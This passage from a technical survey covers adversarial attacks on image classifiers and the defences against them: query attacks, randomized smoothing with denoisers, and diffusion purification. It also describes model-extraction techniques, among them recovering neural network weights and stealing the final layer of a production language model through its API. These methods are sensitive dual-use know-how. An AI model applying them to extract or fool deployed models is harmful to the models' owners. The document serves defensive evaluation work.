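The results for robust models in *BlackboxBench* are less encouraging. Its best score-based attack, MCG, lost only 10 to 15% of its success when it moved from an ordinary ResNet-50 to defended models, including two with adversarial training. Two label-only attacks kept success rates above 70%. All of these attacks had to make the model give a chosen wrong answer, which is harder than the task in *RobustBlack*.

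The attackers' budgets probably explain much of the disagreement. Zheng and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 queries to force a chosen answer, and changes of up to 0.03, nearly twice 4/255. One of their two robust models had also trained only against changes of up to 1/255. But bigger budgets did not help every attack in *RobustBlack*. Even at 16/255 and with twice the queries, TREMBA reached only 38% against the robust ResNet-50, and BASES 14%. A low success rate at 1,000 queries is good evidence about an attacker who can send that many, but much weaker evidence about the owner of a phone, who can send millions.

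Resistance to one kind of black-box attack does not guarantee resistance to another. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) varied the learning rate, the training setting that controls how far the weights move at each step. Lower rates improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, and higher rates improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28%. Their explanation is that a high learning rate gives a smoother model, which takes a larger input change to fool but is also more like the typical surrogate. A customer cannot choose the learning rate, but can test against both kinds of attack.

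### If adversarial training is not an option

A customer who cannot retrain a model should first find out whether a robust version already exists. The supplier may offer one, or the customer may be able to switch to a public one. The loss in clean accuracy varies. Among the models that Zheng and colleagues used, adversarial training at 4/255 lowers clean accuracy from 76% to 64% for ResNet-50 and from 85% to 76% for Swin-B, a newer design.

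If the supplier does not know or will not answer, the customer can run Square Attack on the model. Testing 100 images with up to 1,000 queries each costs at most $240 at Clarifai's old price. The test costs much less on an ordinary model, because the attack succeeds early and then stops. Quick success on nearly every image would show that the model has little protection. Repeated failure is harder to interpret, because the supplier may be distorting the scores the model returns.

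A customer with an ordinary model should assume that a capable attacker will fool it, even if the weights are secret. The customer then needs defences outside the model, but these may not protect it in the same way as adversarial training. Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial training lowers the attacker's success rate but leaves the number of queries about the same. Adding random noise to the inputs forces the attacker to make more queries, but the attacker eventually succeeds nearly as often. Noise is therefore most useful to a defender who can also limit queries. Distorting the scores did better in Zheng and colleagues' tests, but Dashtbani and colleagues have since weakened that defence with an attack designed for it.

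### Rebuilding the model from its answers

An attacker without the target's weights can use queries to approximate the model, which is called model extraction. In its simplest form, the attacker sends many inputs, records the answers, and trains their own network to reproduce them. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues did this to a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. To make their queries more informative, they kept adding synthetic images in the directions where the copy's output changed fastest. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84% of the adversarial examples they built using the copy.

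The copy gives an attacker a better surrogate, but its weights differ from the original's, so the attacker still doesn't have white-box access to the original. Ilyas and colleagues point out that attacks built on copies do not always transfer, especially when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer.

Some attacks recover the actual weights, up to changes that make no difference to the output. They exploit a common type of neuron, the ReLU, which computes w·x + b and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. As the input moves along a straight line, a ReLU network's scores change at a constant rate until some neuron switches on or off. The attacker finds that point and measures the gradient on each side. Suppose the gradient is (1, 4) on one side and (3, 1) on the other, a difference of (2, −3). If a first-layer neuron caused the change, its weights must be in the ratio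 2 to −3. After finding every neuron in the first layer, the attacker can work out that layer's effect and move on to the next.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* used this method on a digit classifier with 100,000 weights. The attack took less than an hour and about 3 million queries, which would cost roughly $7,100 at Clarifai's price. The copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most 2⁻²⁵, about three parts in 100 million. The ratio does not show on which side of the switching point the neuron is active, which remained a problem for deeper networks because trying every combination quickly becomes impossible. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) solved this for a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million weights.

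An attacker may be able to recover a model's weights exactly even if the model returns labels without scores. The decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker can trace the boundary, find the bends and work out the weights from their angles. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) recovered nearly a million weights of a CIFAR-10 network this way.

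These demonstrations used fully connected networks, in which every neuron in a layer receives input from every neuron in the previous one. ResNet-50 is more complicated and has about 25.6 million weights. The attacks also need very precise measurements. An API that accepts only ordinary 8-bit images stops the attacker from making the tiny input changes that locate a switching point, and rounded scores make the gradients harder to measure. An attacker targeting a large image classifier behind an API is therefore more likely to train a copy or use a known public backbone. A small network that takes precise sensor readings and returns precise scores is more exposed to these attacks.

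Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of a much larger system in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). In a language model, this layer multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a matrix W to produce a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is far larger than h, so the score lists for different prompts can vary in only h independent ways. An attacker who collects more than h of these lists can find h by counting the independent ways, then recover W up to an unknown h-by-h transformation.

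For less than $20, they recovered this layer from two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found that h was 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. They also found h for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. The attack depended on an API option that let users raise the scores of chosen words, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. The earlier layers stayed hidden, so the attacker still could not compute a gradient through the whole model.

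## Placing a denoiser in front of the model to get a guarantee

A defender who cannot retrain an ordinary model can still use randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of the input. This provides a guarantee that holds against an attacker who knows the weights. Ordinary models do badly on noisy images, so the defender also needs a denoiser, a network that removes most of the noise from each copy before it reaches the model.

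### Why the vote is hard to overturn

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work uses. It applies to a smoothed classifier g built from the hidden model f. Given an image x, g repeatedly adds new Gaussian noise to every pixel value and gets a label from f, then returns the label that f gave most often. The noise has standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

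Let pA be the probability that f gives the winning class on a noisy copy, and pB the probability that it gives the runner-up. No change to x with an ℓ2 length below R can alter the answer of g, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. Testers often set pB to its largest possible value, 1 − pA, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

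The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and an attacker who adds a change d moves the whole cloud by d. The region of image space where the model f gives class A holds a share pA of the original cloud. The defender does not know the region's shape, so has to assume the worst one, for which moving the cloud by d loses the most votes. Cohen and colleagues show that this worst region has a flat boundary at right angles to d, so the cloud moves straight towards the boundary.

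If pA is 0.977, this boundary lies 2σ away from x. Class A keeps its majority until the centre of the cloud crosses the boundary, so the attacker needs a change of length 2σ, or 0.5 when σ is 0.25. In general, class A's share of the vote after a change d is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖d‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖d‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA).

The argument holds for any f. The function f can be a network of any design, together with whatever resizing or compression the supplier applies, and it can include random steps. The attacker may know everything about f but must not know the noise, so the defender has to draw new noise for every query.

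Certified accuracy is the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a radius of at least a stated size. It is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within that radius.

The formula also cannot be improved without knowing more about f than pA and pB. For a two-class linear classifier, it gives exactly the distance to the decision boundary. In the earlier worked example, the linear classifier had a margin of 1.5 and a weight vector of length 2, so the image was 0.75 from the boundary. Smoothing could certify that image up to a distance of 0.75, which is less than the attack's length of 1.

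More noise allows larger certified radii but destroys more of the picture. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues trained networks on noisy images to prepare them for the vote. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier classified 67% of clean images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, certified accuracy was 12% at radius 3, but clean accuracy fell to 44%.

### What a radius costs in queries

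Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. The defender usually sends the model a small batch of noisy copies, often 100, to find the likely top class, then sends n new copies, counts the votes for that class, and calculates a lower bound on pA that is wrong with probability at most α.

In the best case, all n copies agree and the lower bound on pA is α^(1/n), because any smaller pA would produce a unanimous vote with probability below α. The table uses σ = 0.25, α = 0.001 and Clarifai's 2018 price, and leaves out the first small batch.

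| Copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on pA | Certified radius | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.375 | $0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 | $2.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 | $24 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 | $240 |

Spending a thousand times as much makes the radius about two and a half times as large. A radius of 0.5 takes about 300 unanimous copies, or 72 cents. This fits earlier findings, cited in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), that relatively few samples can give useful certificates.

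Extra queries help much less when the vote is not close to unanimous. If f gives a different class on just one copy in 100, the radius falls from 0.375 to about 0.34. If f gives the winning class on only 90% of noisy copies, the radius can't exceed 0.32 however many queries the defender makes. Making f more reliable on noisy images therefore usually helps more than using a larger sample.

Published certified accuracies often rely on more queries than an API customer could afford. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and colleagues' procedure queries the model with up to 100,000 copies of each ImageNet image, and certifying all 50,000 validation images at that rate takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. Those 5 billion queries would cost $12 million at Clarifai's old price.

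### Why an ordinary model needs a denoiser

Noise with σ = 0.25 has a standard deviation of 64 brightness steps out of 255. People can usually still recognise the picture, but a network trained on clean photographs often misclassifies it. Its votes are spread over many classes, so pA is low and the certified radius is small or zero.

Cohen and colleagues solved this by training f on noisy images, which an outside defender can't do. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) leaves f unchanged and puts a denoiser D in front of it. The defender adds noise to the image, passes it through D, sends the result to f, and counts the votes as before. The certificate remains valid because the theorem applies to any function, including D followed by f. Stronger attacks broke earlier defences that used denoisers to remove the attacker's change. Here D only has to remove the noise the defender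 added, which comes from a known distribution.

The simplest way to train D is to minimise the squared difference between its output and the clean image, ‖D(x + δ) − x‖², where δ is the noise. This needs no access to f and no labels. But the denoised image can be close to the original pixel by pixel and still lack details that f relies on. Salman and colleagues therefore added a stability loss, which is large when f gives the denoised image a different label from the clean one. Denoisers trained with this loss left strange artefacts in the images but gave better certificates.

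Training with the stability loss requires gradients through f. A defender with white-box access can compute them. For a defender without it, Salman and colleagues computed them on surrogate models and hoped that the denoiser would also work with f. These are the certified accuracies for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, at four radii:

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 32% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
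| Denoiser, black-box access to f | 48% | 31% | 12% | 4% |
| Denoiser, white-box access to f | 50% | 33% | 14% | 6% |
| Network trained on noisy images | 62% | 52% | 39% | 29% |

At radius 0.5, the denoiser raises certified accuracy from 4% to 31% without access to the model's weights, and access to them adds only two points. However, the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy in the black-box case is 56%, a large drop from the 76% of an ordinary ResNet-50.

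The small gap between black-box and white-box access probably makes the method look better than it is, because the surrogates, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, were smaller versions of the target with the same kind of training. On CIFAR-10 the gap was much larger, 20% with black-box access against 41% with white-box access at radius 0.5, even though Salman and colleagues tried up to 14 surrogates. A hospital with a diagnostic model of unknown origin might get even worse results.

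A certificate is still valid if the surrogate is poor, but a poor surrogate makes the denoiser less suited to f, so fewer images get a certificate of useful size.

### A test on four commercial APIs

Salman and colleagues also tried the method on image-recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without knowing anything about the models behind them. For each service, they certified 100 random ImageNet images, using 100 noisy copies of each at σ = 0.25. The services return lists of labels with scores, and the researchers counted only the top label.

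Both kinds of denoiser gave higher certified accuracy than no denoiser on all four services. The denoisers trained with the stability loss generally did best, although their training used only ResNet surrogates. So a customer can put a denoiser in front of a closed commercial model and get a valid certificate. At Clarifai's old price, the 10,000 queries for one service and one denoiser would cost $24.

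Salman and colleagues used only 100 copies to save money, which kept the certificates small. With their usual failure probability of 0.001, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 0.375, so no image in the main test could have reached 0.5, the radius at which most papers report their headline results. Certified accuracy rose when they increased the sample to 1,000 copies on Azure.

### Using a diffusion model as the denoiser

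Salman and colleagues had to train a new denoiser for each noise level, which took about nine hours on four GPUs for ImageNet and another 36 to 42 hours for the stability loss. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by using a public diffusion model, a type of image generator. Diffusion models are trained to remove Gaussian noise from images at many noise levels, which is what smoothing requires.

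The diffusion model mixes image and noise in fixed proportions at each of its numbered timesteps. At timestep t its input is √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · noise, and αₜ falls as t rises. The method works as follows:

1. Choose σ and find the timestep at which (1 − αₜ)/αₜ = σ², so that the ratio of noise to image is the same in both systems.
2. Add noise of size σ to the image and multiply the result by √αₜ.
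3. Run the diffusion model once at that timestep and take its estimate of the clean image.
4. Send the estimate to the classifier and record the label.
5. Repeat with new noise, take the majority vote, and compute the radius as before.

The diffusion model uses pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as usual. Noise of 0.25 on the usual scale therefore becomes 0.5 in step 1, which gives αₜ = 0.8. The defender halves the final radius to convert it back to the usual scale.

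Image generators normally apply the denoiser hundreds of times, removing a little noise each time. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate on images denoised in a single pass than in many. They suggest that the first pass already has all the available information about the original picture, while each later pass adds new noise and replaces lost details with invented ones. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) likewise reports that extra denoising steps add variance. A single pass also takes hundreds of times less computation, which matters when every certificate requires denoising thousands of noisy copies of the image.

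Carlini and colleagues combined an off-the-shelf diffusion model and classifier to reach a certified accuracy of 71.1% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, with 82.8% accuracy on clean images. The best earlier result was 57%, from networks trained specifically for smoothing. At radius 3, the diffusion method did worse, with 13.1% compared with about 23% for the best specially trained network.

Part of the improvement over Salman and colleagues comes from the classifier. The newer test used BEiT, a large network that was trained on extra data and classifies 88.6% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, about 12 points more than ResNet-50. The diffusion model was also trained on ImageNet. An online shop could probably use the same diffusion model for its sellers' photos, but a hospital would need one trained on scans like its own.

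### Errors that the denoiser introduces

A denoiser never recovers the original image perfectly. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) write its output as the clean image plus √((1 − αₜ)/αₜ) times the difference between the true noise and the denoiser's estimate of it. This factor equals σ, the noise level, so the same error in estimating the noise distorts the image more at higher noise levels. The classifier then receives images unlike those it was trained on, a problem called covariate shift.

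To fix this, they search for noise that makes the denoised image as confusing as possible, then train the classifier on the resulting images. On 100 ImageNet images at radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 62% with an untouched classifier, 68% after ordinary fine-tuning on denoised images, and 74% with their method. At radius 3, the figures were 13%, 22% and 29%.

The 74% is among the best published results, but an outside defender can't achieve it because it requires retraining the classifier. For an untouched model, Carlini and colleagues' 71.1% is more relevant. You can't tell from the two figures which method is better, because the 74% was measured on a tenth as many images and with a different classifier. A customer could show the supplier the gain from 62% to 74% and ask for a version of the model tuned to denoised images.

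Classification may also be one of the easier tasks for this defence. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) put a diffusion denoiser in front of DINOv2, a public vision network that other systems build on, and measured performance on four tasks. At high noise levels, denoising reduced performance on clean images by 14 to 33% in classification, retrieval and segmentation (marking out the objects in a picture). The error in estimating distances from a photograph grew by as much as 57%. In one denoised photo of a boat, the segmentation missed the boat entirely.

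Low noise preserved performance but gave poor protection. SIA, an attack that randomly resizes, shifts and flips the image while computing how to alter it, cut classification accuracy to 2.2% with the denoiser in place, even though its computation left the denoiser out. Attacks that included the denoising step weakened the low-noise defence further.

These failures do not contradict the theorem. Belousov and colleagues denoised each image once, without taking a vote, and their attacker could change every pixel value by 3/255. On an image of this size, those changes can add up to an ℓ2 length of 4.6, well beyond what a low-noise vote could certify. Diffusion purification cleans an image without certifying the answer, so evidence of its robustness has to come from tests like theirs.

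### Choosing the noise for each image

Any fixed σ is a compromise, because some images keep their class under heavy noise and others lose it under light noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second network to choose σ for each image. The attacker might change that choice, so the defender also smooths the second network and certifies that its choice stays the same within some radius. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii, and their failure probabilities are added together.

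On ImageNet, this improved certified accuracy by a relative 8.6% at radius 0.5, 17.1% at 1.0 and 9.1% at 1.5, with about 60% more computation per prediction. Sun and colleagues' full method also trains the classifier, which an outside defender can't do, but such a defender could still produce the labels for training the second network. Those labels come from certifying each training image at several noise levels, using only 100 copies per level, and this requires only the classifier's answers.

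### Training a denoiser through queries alone

Zhang and colleagues designed their method, ZO-AE-DS, for defenders who have no suitable diffusion model and no surrogate. The method keeps the stability loss but estimates its gradient by querying f, much as a score-based attacker does. ZO stands for zeroth-order (meaning that it works without true gradients), AE for autoencoder, and DS for denoised smoothing.

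The defender can compute gradients through the denoiser, which is its own network, but must estimate how the loss responds to changes in the image that the denoiser passes to f. As in the NES attack, it can estimate this from q random directions. The variance of the estimate is proportional to d/q, where d is the number of values in the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an estimate from 192 directions has a large error, and the denoiser trained this way had a certified accuracy of only 5.06% at radius 0.5. Changing one value at a time gives a far more accurate gradient but takes more than 3,000 queries per image at every training step.

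Zhang and colleagues reduced d instead. They trained an autoencoder on clean images and placed it between the denoiser and f. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers (192 in this case), and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that list. They then froze the decoder and treated it as part of the black box. The defender now needs queries only to measure how the loss responds to the 192 numbers, and can do this with 193 queries, one for the starting point and one for each number changed. Everything before the list can use ordinary gradients, so the defender can train the denoiser and the encoder together.

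| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, no autoencoder, 192 random directions | 44.8% | 5.06% |
| Queries, autoencoder, 192 random directions | 63.1% | 27.8% |
| Queries, autoencoder, one number at a time | 72.2% | 35.5% |
| True gradients, no autoencoder | 71.8% | 30.2% |
| True gradients, autoencoder | 76.0% | 38.5% |

The query-trained system beat a denoiser trained with true gradients but no autoencoder. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because compressing the image smooths it further. But compression lowers certified accuracy on larger images. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the autoencoder had to compress each image by a factor of 130, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 43.1%, compared with 68.9% for a white-box denoiser without an autoencoder.

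The main obstacle is the number of queries. Training for 600 passes over 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 193 queries per image in each pass, takes about 5.8 billion queries. That would cost almost $14 million at Clarifai's old price, or take six years at Google's 2019 rate limit. When Zhang and colleagues ran the classifier locally on their own GPU, the same training took about 29 minutes per pass, or 12 days in total. The method is therefore realistic for someone who can freely run a sealed copy of the model, but not for someone who pays per query.

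The vote uses only the model's top labels, but the training also requires its scores, because a small change to one of the 192 numbers rarely changes the top label.

Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser*, replaced the denoiser with a UNet, whose shortcut connections carry fine detail past the compressed layers. Their best version reached 42.9% at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, against 33.2% in their own run of ZO-AE-DS. On STL-10, which has larger pictures, it reached 47.3%, against 26.1% for ZO-AE-DS.

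The CIFAR-10 improvement may shrink under strict black-box access. One part of the training loss compares the model's features for clean and denoised images, but many APIs do not return features. With only the part that compares predictions, certified accuracy was 36.0%, about the same as Zhang and colleagues' original result. The version with 100 queries scored slightly higher than the one with 192, so small differences between these figures mean little. The best version uses two queries instead of one to measure each number, which doubles the total to about 11.5 billion queries.

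An existing diffusion model is a better first choice wherever one fits the data. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested Carlini and colleagues' method with an unmodified ResNet-110, the same network design that Zhang and colleagues defended. The method certified 45.2% of 500 CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 without any training queries. Training through queries makes sense for data that no public diffusion model covers, such as unusual scans or sensor readings, if the defender has enough examples.

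### Changes outside the certified radius

An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is small for a large image. It allows a change of 127 brightness steps in one pixel value, or about 4 steps in each of 1,000 values. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and brightening all of them by one step out of 255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.5. The classifier's prediction would very likely stay the same after that change, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

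Most attacks described so far fall outside the radius too. An attacker who may change every value by 4/255, as in the tests of adversarially trained ImageNet models, can produce a change of length 6.1. Square Attack at ε = 0.05 can reach 19. A certified accuracy of 71% at radius 0.5 therefore can't be compared with the robust accuracies of the adversarially trained models. It also doesn't show that a smoothed classifier would stop either attack. Smoothing can be adapted to other norms by using other kinds of noise, and to text by inserting or deleting words, but each certificate covers only the kind of change it was designed for.

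Many realistic changes do not fit any of these norms. Rotating a photo slightly, moving it sideways by a few pixels or putting a sticker on the product can alter many pixel values by a large amount while leaving the object easy to recognise. A seller can also photograph a banned item from another angle to try to get it past the shop's filter.

The certificate guarantees that the answer is stable within the radius, but that answer may be wrong. g can misclassify a clean scan and still have a large certified radius. Someone may also have altered the scan before the hospital received it. A certificate for the received scan still helps because distance is symmetric. If the radius is 0.5, any original within 0.5 of the received scan would have been given the same answer. The failure probability applies to each image separately, so at α = 0.001 a million certificates could include up to about 1,000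 false ones. If the supplier updates the model, votes collected from the old version can't be used to certify the new one.

### Every prediction needs the vote

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so the defender has to take a vote on every image, including the great majority that nobody has attacked. At Clarifai's old price, a shop that checks 10,000 photos a day would pay $24 a day to query each photo once and $2,400 to query 100 noisy copies of each. A vote without a certificate can use fewer copies, perhaps 10, but close votes are harder to settle, so the classifier has to abstain more often.

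Denoising adds to the computation. Carlini and colleagues report that one pass through their diffusion model and classifier takes 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 data-centre GPU. At that rate, the 10,000 copies they used for each ImageNet certificate would take one GPU about four hours. A defender who sends the denoised copies to an API still has to run the diffusion model locally.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reduces the computation by weakening the guarantee. It replaces the full certificate with a quick test, such as whether the model's top score on one noisy copy of the input exceeds a threshold. The defender sets the threshold on a sample of clean images so that, averaged over future inputs, the test approves an attacker-flipped answer at most, say, 5% of the time.

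On ImageNet, at a radius of only 0.14, the full certificate accepted 70% of images, using 2,000 model calls per image. The quick test accepted 56% with 51 calls per image, 50 of them to choose the label. Using the full certificate only on images the quick test did not accept raised the share to 72%, with an average of 829 calls per image.

The 5% is an average, and Zargarbashi and colleagues say that it may not hold for a particular input, class or group. It also depends on the original images, before any attack, coming from the same source as the clean sample. This is more likely to be true for the hospital than for the shop, because the shop's sellers can choose which photo to submit.

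## Cleaning inputs without a guarantee

A defender who cannot make enough queries to take a vote on every image can clean each image once and send the result to the model f. This takes one query per image instead of a hundred or more, but the answer has no proven guarantee. The defender has only test results to rely on, and most of the early results for these defences were far too high.

### Compression, rounding and cropping

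The simplest cleaning methods rely on the attacker's changes being finer than anything that matters in the picture. JPEG compression represents each small block as a mixture of smooth and fine patterns, and rounds the fine ones most heavily. Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. Smoothing replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. Random cropping cuts out part of the image and enlarges it, so a change tuned to exact pixel positions no longer lines up with the model's filters. A customer who controls the inputs can use any of these methods.

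*Counter-Samples* (Bokobza and Mirsky, 2024) tested several such cleaning steps in front of an ordinary ResNet-50, using ten query attacks on ImageNet pictures. The attackers could send 10,000 queries through the cleaner and change each pixel value by up to 0.05. The last three columns show how often an attack failed on an image that the model had classified correctly. SignOPT, like HopSkipJump, uses only labels.

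| Cleaner | Clean accuracy | Square Attack fails | HopSkipJump fails | SignOPT fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0% | 60% | 16% |
| JPEG | 73.8% | 0% | 79% | 93% |
| Fewer brightness levels | 66.2% | 0% | 75% | 90% |
| Smoothing | 68.8% | 0% | 68% | 83% |

Label-only attackers make tiny changes to an input to find the decision boundary, and rounding erases many of those changes. Square Attack changes whole blocks of pixels by the full ε, which is probably why the cleaners never stopped it. The cleaners also did more harm on small images. On CIFAR-10, for example, JPEG compression lowered clean accuracy from 92.1% to 79.4%.

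In the online-shop example, a seller who guesses that the shop compresses its photos can compress each trial photo before sending it to the vendor's API.

### Getting a gradient through the cleaner

A white-box attacker wants the gradient through the cleaner and the model together. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists three ways a defence can make this gradient hard to use. A step like rounding has no useful gradient ("shattered"). A random step gives a different gradient each time ("stochastic"). A long loop multiplies so many factors that the gradient becomes too small or too large to use ("vanishing" or "exploding").

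The answer to shattered gradients is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), the formal name for the trick that defeated pixel rounding in the earlier example. The attacker runs the real cleaner g going forwards, but going backwards pretends that g left the image alone:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at the point x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at the point g(x̂)

This works when the cleaned image closely resembles the original. If it doesn't, the attacker can replace the cleaning function g with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. The attacker still has to use the real g on the forward pass, because replacing it there too made the attack much weaker or useless in the cases the paper describes.

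For random defences the attacker uses Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If t is a random transformation such as a crop, then

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

so the attacker can draw several transformations, compute a gradient for each and average them. Averaging 20 draws makes the random error about four and a half times smaller.

*Obfuscated Gradients* used these tools to reduce a model's accuracy on ImageNet to 0% despite a published set of input transformations, including cropping, bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. The attack typically changed each pixel value by little more than one brightness step. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 9% for a defence that cleaned images with a generative model.

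Some signs of a spoiled gradient are easy to check for. One is that a black-box attack beats a white-box one, as Square Attack beat PGD on the digit classifier described earlier. Another is that an attack fails on some images even when it can change them without limit. An attacker who can replace the whole image should always succeed, so the failure must come from the attack.

### Cleaning with a diffusion model

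The best-known cleaner of this kind is DiffPure, from Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It uses a public diffusion model and works on any classifier without retraining:

1. Choose a time t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (pure noise). Nie and colleagues mostly used 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for ImageNet.
2. Mix the image with noise in the diffusion model's fixed proportions for time t*.
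3. Run the diffusion model backwards from t* to 0, removing a little noise at each step and adding a little fresh randomness.
4. Send the result to the classifier once.

With the usual noise schedule, t* = 0.1 gives noise of about 43 brightness steps, about five times the largest change a CIFAR-10 attacker may make. This noise is meant to mask the attack so that the diffusion model can redraw the picture without it. The attack survives if t* is too small, but too large a value can change the object itself.

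Nie and colleagues prove that noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. They also prove that the distance between the cleaned image and the clean original is at most the size of the attack plus two terms that grow with t*. Neither result guarantees the right label. This upper limit is lowest at t* = 0, where the defender does nothing, so the evidence that DiffPure works comes from its experiments.

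DiffPure's results looked excellent. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it had 89.0% clean accuracy and 70.6% robust accuracy, the latter about five points above the best comparable adversarially trained model without extra training data. On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-50 behind DiffPure had 67.8% clean accuracy and 40.9% robust accuracy. DiffPure also held up against attacks that adversarial training had not prepared for. Under StAdv, which bends the image slightly instead of recolouring it, accuracy was 55% with DiffPure and 4.8% with a model trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

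Nie and colleagues tested against an attacker who knew the defence and the weights, and who averaged over 20 random draws. The test's weak point was how it computed the gradient. Ordinary back-propagation takes too much memory because it has to store every denoising step, so they used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time. The result is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.

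### How DiffPure's figures fell

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a cruder method that worked better. They removed the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the process fit in memory and they could back-propagate through it directly. With this method, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell by more than 27 points.

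Other defences did worse. GDMP, a diffusion cleaner that uses the original input to guide each step, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1% under direct gradients. DISCO, which uses a different kind of network, fell from 47.2% to zero. SODEF scored 49.3% under direct gradients, below the 53.7% that the same classifier scored with no defence. BPDA had broken the earlier cleaners but left DiffPure at 81.5%, probably because BPDA treats the cleaner as if it left the input unchanged, and a diffusion model redraws too much detail for that to be a good approximation.

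The tests kept getting harder. *DiffAttack* (2023) describes an attack built for diffusion cleaners, and *ADBM* (2024) argues that the tests of DiffPure were still insufficient and uses full gradients with many random draws. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in the earlier gradient code. Because of rounding, some of it probably ran the backward pass at slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Once they had corrected the gradients, specialized attacks such as DiffAttack had no consistent advantage over the ordinary attack. They argue that this is because the diffusion model is itself a neural network, so an attacker with an accurate gradient can steer it into drawing the wrong picture.

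Kassis and colleagues also objected to judging an attack on a single cleaning, so they counted an attack as successful if any of ten cleanings failed. Suppose an adversarial image has a 10% chance of fooling the classifier each time it is cleaned. The defence will usually pass a test that cleans the image once, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of getting through. The researchers also tried a majority vote over the ten cleanings, without certification, as a fairer way to deploy the defence.

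Their last attack replaces the ε limit with a threshold on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people. It changes neighbouring pixels together, in smooth patches that noise does not remove. The table shows DiffPure's results on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues' rows use a larger classifier than Nie and colleagues' row.

| Test | Attack | What counts as the answer | Robust accuracy |
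|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | One cleaning | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, adjoint gradients | One cleaning | 74.4% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, direct gradients | One cleaning | 46.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | Majority of 10 | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | Any failure in 10 | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Smooth changes, no ε limit | Majority of 128 | 3.1% |

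The last row measures resistance to a different kind of change, so it doesn't correct the rows above it. It still matters because a real attacker has no reason to keep changes within ε. Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure did not help, as accuracy under the smooth attack was 0.8%.

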